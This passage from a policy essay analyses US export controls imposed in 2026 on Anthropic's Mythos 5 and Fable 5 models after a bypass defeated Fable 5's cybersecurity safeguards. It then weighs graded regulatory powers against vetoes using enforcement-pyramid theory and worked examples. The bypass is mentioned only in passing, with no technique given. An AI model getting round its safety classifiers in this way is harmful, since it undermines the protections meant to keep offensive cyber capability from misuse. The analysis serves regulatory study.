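The order's focus on foreigners can also be read in two ways. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the order as a safety intervention made with the wrong instrument, and suggests officials targeted foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only tool immediately available. Some European lawmakers saw a "kill switch" that Washington could use against them. IAPP's explanation fits the bypass better, since Americans could use it too. But Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to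 partners too closely linked to China, so officials may also have been worried about foreign access itself.

### How each step measures up

A good graded measure is proportionate to the risk, treats similar companies alike, and has a stated reason, published terms and a known condition for ending it. The informal request on 12 June was the right place to start, because it was mild and could have solved the problem within hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the request was poorly carried out, because a company given 90 minutes and no details cannot tell what to repair.

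The three letters did better as the weeks passed.

| Standard | Order of 12 June | Partial return of 26 June | Withdrawal of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated reason** | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, with no evidence attached | "Appropriate safeguards", not described | A new evaluation of the risk, not published |
| **Proportion** | Poor | Better for Mythos 5; Fable 5 stayed off | Good, if the classifier works as described |
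| **Exit criterion** | None in the letter | None for Fable 5 | Controls gone, but Commerce may bring them back |
| **Published terms** | Known from a leaked copy | Known from a leaked copy | Lutnick announced the decision; the commitments emerged through Reuters |
| **Equal treatment** | Only Anthropic received an order | No public criteria for joining the list | The promises apply only to Anthropic |

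The first order is weakest on proportionality, especially for Mythos 5. The bypass defeated safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5's approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the bypass was no reason to cut them off, and they lost a defensive tool for two weeks. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warns that such a ban could shut out the researchers needed to fix the fault.

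The administration had a condition of sorts for lifting the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that on 13 June Sacks said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the bypass. That condition was specific enough to act on, but it came from a former official on social media, and Lutnick's letter did not include it. By the end of the month, the terms also included cooperation on future models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

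On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had asked for most of the missing information. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists their questions, including what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the controls and whether other models had the same capability. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

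The charge of unequal treatment is harder to judge. OpenAI soon had to limit GPT-5.6 as well, which supports the official's claim that the government was applying a capability threshold. But OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order afterwards, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Without a published threshold, officials cannot easily show that the dispute did not influence the order.

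Anthropic could technically have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it built the new classifier, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Export law lets Commerce control who receives a technology but gives it no obvious way to order such a change, so it had to negotiate for the safeguard. Commerce could still have made the rules clearer. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could use an existing category for newly controlled items to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance which models need a licence.

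## Are graded powers more credible than a veto

When Anthropic left Fable 5 running after officials asked it to fix or withdraw the model, the Commerce Department had no obvious intermediate step. It went from a phone call to an order that ended up cutting off every user. Scholars of regulation have long argued that such a gap weakens an authority, because companies doubt it will issue so severe an order and so ignore its milder requests.

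### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) set out the best-known theory of graded enforcement in *Responsive Regulation*. In their example, a regulator first tries to persuade a company that breaks the rules. If that fails, it escalates in turn to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. They draw these steps as a pyramid. The size of each layer represents the share of cases the regulator handles at that level, and most cases should end at the bottom.

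The regulator moves between levels by tit for tat. It cooperates while the company does, gets tougher when the company cheats, and relents when the company complies again. The political scientist John Scholz applied this strategy to regulation in 1984, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite think a regulator with only one drastic sanction is in a weak position, because a very severe law can lead to too little enforcement. A broadcasting authority whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air will find this "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" for all but the most extraordinary offences. The stations know that, so they have little to fear. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the authority to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional army.

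A regulator with only a few sanctions has a similar problem, because it may not have one that suits the offence. Suppose an AI law provides two penalties of medium severity. Both are too harsh for a developer that files a report a week late, so the regulator lets it off. But a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model may still make a profit after paying the penalty.

The pyramid also gives companies less reason to stall. A company that expects to negotiate may delay even when it can afford to comply, because delaying postpones the expense and may win concessions. If penalties and inspections increase while it holds out, the company no longer benefits from waiting.

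Braithwaite had earlier helped to classify 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. It included drug and vehicle safety regulators, which could keep a product off the market after a company had spent a fortune developing it. That power is close to a veto over a frontier model. But the data could not be used to measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their goals, so the study shows only that strong powers and gentle enforcement often go together.

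A severe power's credibility is most at risk when a regulator first uses it. If the regulator loses in court or gives in to political pressure, companies may stop believing its other threats too. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a single famous victory can instead strengthen an agency's reputation for a long time. In June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a mere request to limit GPT-5.6, which fits this idea, although OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate.

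### Why regulators do not always escalate

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that the pyramid was a considerable advance but doubt that regulators can always escalate through its levels. They draw on 50 interviews about enforcement by Britain's environment department, in areas from fishing to illegal dumping.

Gradual escalation may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks. If a model could help someone spread a dangerous pathogen, the regulator cannot wait to see whether the developer ignores a warning letter. It may have to start with one of its strongest powers. The same is true before a developer publishes a model's weights.

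In less extreme cases, a regulator may keep using its mildest measures for too long because it lacks the next sanction or fears the political consequences and the reaction of business. Some officials hesitate to take even a mild measure unless their evidence would support a severe one. British fisheries inspectors, for instance, gave written warnings in some cases only if the same evidence would probably have stood up in court, so a warning saved little effort.

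Baldwin and Black also explain why companies may not respond as the theory predicts:

- Competitors and industry culture may influence a company more than its regulator does.
- Several regulators may send it conflicting messages. OpenAI had to deal with two White House offices and the Commerce Department over a single release.
- The two sides may not meet often enough for tit for tat to work. Developers release only a few flagship models in the time a factory inspector might make dozens of visits.

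They also cite an objection about fairness from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. If the regulator's response depends on how cooperative a company is, a cooperative developer whose model does great harm may receive a light penalty while an uncooperative one is punished for a small breach.

Braithwaite has since adapted the theory so that regulators would still start by talking, but escalate according to the company's motives and abilities. They would negotiate with a well-meaning company, deter a calculating one and take away the licence of one that is incompetent or irrational.

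Most of these difficulties would also affect a regulator that had only a veto. If officials are too afraid of business to impose a fine, they are unlikely to ban the industry's best product. The important exception is catastrophic risk, where a regulator with many mild options may waste time on them.

### What companies told researchers

Researchers have rarely tested the whole theory. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked companies how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations and how they had reacted to the agency. They tested two versions of the theory. In one, the agency plays tit for tat. In the other, which draws on restorative justice, the agency shows disapproval but treats the company with respect, so that the company wants to put things right.

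They found little evidence that the agency used a tit-for-tat strategy. Where it did, they found slight evidence that companies changed their behaviour, but not their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. The results neither confirm nor refute the pyramid, because the researchers could not properly test a strategy that the agency rarely used.

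In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used the same survey to study opinions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Its chairman until 2003, Allan Fels, was known for publicising cases against large companies. They sent questionnaires to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses and received 999 usable replies (43%) between mid-2004 and mid-2005. They sorted 898 of the companies by their view of the regulator.

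| View of the regulator | Companies | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threatening | 415 | 46% |
| Unthreatening | 312 | 35% |
| Both strong and fair | 171 | 19% |

Companies that considered the regulator a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that considered it both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes to the law. This supports the theory, but fewer than a fifth of the companies saw the regulator that way. The researchers thought that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

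The companies reported on themselves, and a single survey cannot show what caused what. A well-run company may think better of its regulator because it has less to fear from it. The survey also measured how companies managed compliance, not how often they broke the law.

The *Responsive Regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists later research as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. Braithwaite, the theory's best-known advocate, selected this research, and it concerns industries whose regulators have far more experience than any AI regulator.

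### When a condition replaces a veto

A calculation shows how a regulator might choose between approving a model, attaching a condition and refusing it. Let H be the harm the regulator expects if it approves the model without conditions. A veto removes all the harm but costs the regulator 100, including lost benefits to the public, litigation and political trouble. A condition removes 60% of the harm and costs 15. The numbers are invented and share the same unit, such as millions of euros.

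The regulator chooses the lowest total of remaining harm and cost:

- approval: H
- condition: 0.4H + 15
- veto: 100

If the regulator can only approve or refuse, it refuses when H exceeds 100. If it can also attach the condition, it does so once H exceeds 25, because 0.4H + 15 is then less than H. It refuses only once H exceeds 212.5, because 0.4H + 15 is then more than 100.

| Expected harm | Decision with only a veto | Harm left | Decision with both powers | Harm left |
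|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 20 | Approve | 20 | Approve | 20 |
| 50 | Approve | 50 | Condition | 20 |
| 150 | Veto | 0 | Condition | 60 |
| 250 | Veto | 0 | Veto | 0 |

At H = 50, the graded power makes people safer, because the regulator would otherwise have approved the model as it was. At H = 150, it makes them less safe. The regulator still prefers the condition to a veto, since its total is 75 instead of 100, but the public bears harm of 60 that a veto would have prevented.

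The overall effect therefore depends on how dangerous models usually are. If H is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the graded power reduces the average remaining harm from 50 to about 22. If the range is 0 to 300, it raises the average from about 17 to 31, because the condition replaces many vetoes.

That second result assumes that the regulator would really refuse every model with H above 100. Suppose instead that a veto causes a loss of 300, because the developer is a national champion and its model took billions to train. If H is still between 0 and 300, a regulator that has only a veto would never use it.

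| Cost of a veto | Average harm left with only a veto | Average harm left with both powers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 17 | 31 |
| 300 | 150 | 61 |

With these figures, the result reverses once a veto costs more than about 190, and adding the condition then reduces harm. Graded powers are most useful when a threat of refusal is least believable, as is probably true when a government faces its own leading developer.

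The calculation also shows why a regulator needs a stricter power to back up a condition. Suppose the regulator again loses 100 by using the veto, H is 150, and the developer breaks the condition, so the harm returns to 150. The regulator would now rather lose 100 by stopping the model than accept the harm. Its threat to veto is therefore credible, even though it would not have started with a veto.

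At H = 50, the same threat is not credible because a veto would cost twice as much as the harm. But if a restriction removed 80% of the harm and cost 30, the regulator would be better off imposing it than doing nothing, since the cost plus the remaining harm of 10 would total 40, less than 50. The option to restrict matters even more after release, when a complete stop costs more.

### When a company keeps a condition

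A company that cares only about money meets a condition if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the cost of complying. If the company is a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's 3% cap limits a fine to €600 million. If the developer thinks the Commission has a 25% chance of detecting a breach, its expected fine is at most €150 million, so it will break a condition that would cost €200 million to meet.

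The Commission could change this by raising the chance of detection above one third. A fine of more than €800 million would also be enough, but that is over 4% of turnover and so above the cap. The remaining option is to make the developer believe that a breach could lead to something worse than a fine.

Suppose a restriction would cost the developer another €1 billion in profit. Let q be the chance that the Commission would impose it after detecting a breach. The developer complies if:

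0.25 × (600 + 1,000q) > 200

This is true when q is more than 20%. The restriction need not be certain, or even likely, to change the developer's decision.

| What the developer expects if caught | Expected loss | Does it keep the €200 million condition? |
|---|---:|---|
| The maximum fine | €150 million | No |
| The maximum fine and a 10% chance of restriction | €175 million | No |
| The maximum fine and a 30% chance of restriction | €225 million | Yes |
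| Half the maximum fine and a 30% chance of restriction | €150 million | No |

Developers had little basis for estimating q in late 2026, because the Commission had announced no fines, evaluations or restrictions under its new powers. Christoph had argued in May that the AI Office's first months of enforcement would affect how seriously developers took the rules. He pointed to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its first proceedings within months. He thought platforms took the law more seriously as a result, although none was fined in the first year. If he is right, a regulator can build credibility with moderate measures before it uses a severe one.

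Real companies do not decide only by multiplying probabilities. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, question the assumption that higher sanctions automatically produce more compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite think that most people in business obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that constant threats can destroy this goodwill. The calculation best describes a developer that considers a condition pointless and faces pressure from competitors, which is also the developer a regulator has most reason to worry about.

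Some regulators have managed with weak penalties by bluffing. In the 1980s the sociologist Keith Hawkins studied British water pollution inspectors, who could expect courts to impose only tiny fines. They spoke of the humiliation of a court appearance and made prosecution sound inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this would work for long in a more litigious country. An AI regulator should not count on bluffing, because a frontier developer has good lawyers who can check the fines in Article 101.

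### Arguments for graded powers

The most obvious advantage of a graded power is that it is less disruptive to use. A government that would not keep GPT-5.6 off the market for a year could still ask OpenAI to limit it for 13 days. But a condition needs much more supervision than a veto, because someone has to check it for as long as it lasts. In the calculation above, if supervision raised the cost of the condition from 15 to 60, the condition would never be better than both approval and a veto. The extra supervision is a serious problem for an authority as thinly staffed as the AI Office.

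A regulator can also act on weaker evidence if the measure is mild. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of causing harm of 500 and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is 50, which justifies the condition but not a veto. But officials who need little evidence can also act on a hunch or a grudge, and Apple's long wait in China shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether they have. Written reasons and a right of appeal reduce that risk, though they make the mild measure slower.

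Graded powers also make mistakes easier to correct, as when California sent Cruise back to testing with safety drivers. But regulators often find it easier to relax a measure than to tighten one, so reversibility is a better argument for starting with a small release than for approving a doubtful model and planning to fix it later.

### Arguments against them

A regulator that can always attach another condition may never refuse anything. In the calculation, making the condition available raised the level of harm at which the regulator chose a veto from 100 to 212.5. The FDA's accelerated approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm may be a real example of a regulator choosing a condition over a refusal.

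Defenders of graded powers can answer that regulators often could not realistically have refused a model anyway. That argument is strong for a national champion's flagship model but weak for a model from an unknown start-up, which a government could easily refuse. As a check on itself, a regulator can record, before it discusses conditions, whether it would refuse the model if no conditions were available. If so, it should have to explain why the condition it imposes instead is good enough.

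Negotiation also lets the developer, which knows its model better than the regulator does, offer safeguards that look impressive but achieve little. If the regulator believes that a condition removes 60% of the harm but it actually removes only 20%, a model with H = 150 will still cause harm of 120. The regulator would have done better to refuse. It can test the safeguard before accepting it, but that gives up some of the speed that made the settlement attractive.

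Graded powers may also weaken the incentive to prepare a good safety case. If the regulator can only veto, a developer whose model has an expected harm of 150 has to reduce it to 100 to get approval. If the regulator can impose a condition instead, the developer can sell the model without that reduction. The effect is reversed for a less dangerous model. With an expected harm of 80, a developer facing only a veto would get approval without doing anything, but if the regulator can also impose a condition, the developer can avoid it by reducing the harm to 25.

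The incentive therefore becomes weaker for dangerous models and stronger for moderately risky ones. Its strength depends on how much the developer dislikes the condition. Chinese companies prepare thoroughly before filing because every correction keeps them off the market for longer. Developers have much less reason to prepare if a condition lets them start selling at once.

The cases suggest that a mild measure needs to be backed by the power to suspend a product or feature. TikTok gave up its rewards programme soon after the Commission threatened to suspend it, and OpenAI made seven changes for the Italian authority while ChatGPT was blocked. Facebook and Twitter, however, broke consent orders that let them keep earning money. These companies faced very different demands, so the comparison does not settle these arguments.

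### Automatic triggers

Legislators can make the threat of a severe measure more credible by taking the decision away from officials who might hesitate. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it. Since the army cannot retreat, its enemy knows that it will fight.

American banking law contains such a rule, known as prompt corrective action. Baldwin and Black cite it as a case where the legislature decided in advance how the regulator must respond when a bank's capital falls to certain levels. At the lowest level, the authorities normally have to take over the bank within 90 days. Even so, hundreds of American banks failed after 2008, at great cost to the deposit insurance fund. A bank's reported capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad, so the rule can take effect too late.

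Rosenbacke and colleagues use Credit Suisse to show what can happen when a regulator is free to wait. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its regulatory powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor's decisions not to act to be recorded so that someone else can review them.

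They propose a completion rule for AI developers. A developer would publish in advance what it must finish before taking the next important step, such as training or releasing a more capable model. The list might include safety tests and reviews of earlier incidents. The developer would also publish how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. They use the term "review debt" for problems still unresolved when work on the next model begins.

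A developer acting alone could publish the rule and the two times. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make the pause binding only after a set number of developers had agreed to it, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. Their proposal is conceptual, and they say that none of the theories behind it proves it would work. Three of the four authors also disclose that they develop tools for this kind of decision review.

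They concede that a fixed rule still requires judgement. People have to define the trigger, measure it and decide whether the developer has reached it, and the developer can dispute each step. If the trigger is a number of successful attacks, the argument will be about what counts as successful.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a quarterly test has a 2% chance of failing a model that is safe enough. Over three years, or 12 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If each failure led to a worldwide withdrawal, the government would probably suspend the rule the first time it affected an important company. An automatic trigger is more credible if it starts a measure that a company with a safe model could survive, such as a week without new customers while the laboratory repeats the test.

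### Approvals that expire

Another way to overcome hesitation is to let an approval expire unless the regulator renews it. The developer must then come back with evidence, and the regulator does not have to decide to withdraw the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest the same rule inside companies, where AI agents would stop on a fixed date unless a named person renewed their permission.

An expiring approval would have helped with Makena, a drug that stayed on sale for about four years after its trial failed. But expiry does not guarantee a quick decision. The EU still delayed for a long time over the muscular dystrophy drug Translarna.

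An expiry date could also cause harm if the regulator is late. Hospitals should not lose their software because an official was ill. Legislators could solve this by making the consequences gradual. On the expiry date, the developer would have to stop accepting new customers, and 60 days later switch off the riskiest functions.

Emergency orders need an end date too. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short emergency stops that only an independent body can extend.

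### Who has to prove what, and by which standard

A refusal is more credible when the developer has the burden of proof, because the regulator can refuse by pointing to missing evidence. This makes the refusal easier to defend in court, but no more popular with customers or politicians.

The developer still needs published criteria for what counts as enough. These constrain both timid and hostile regulators, because outsiders can see when a regulator ignores its own criteria.

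Publishing a rule can make a veto more credible, because the regulator would lose reputation by breaking it. In the earlier example, the regulator can choose between a condition costing 15 and a veto costing 100. If it has announced that it will refuse any model with an expected harm H above 120, and breaking this promise would cost it 40 in lost reputation, then the condition costs 0.4H + 55 in total for a model above that line. The veto costs less whenever H exceeds 112.5, so the regulator has reason to keep its promise. Without the announcement, it would have preferred the condition for H up to 212.5.

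This works only if people notice the broken promise and care about it. The American framework of 2026 could not have that effect on the public while it remained secret.

The design of these powers can make an override visible. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that anyone who overrides a stop must do so under their own name and publish the reason. But no design can bind a government determined to override it, prevent a court from suspending an order or stop a developer from moving abroad.
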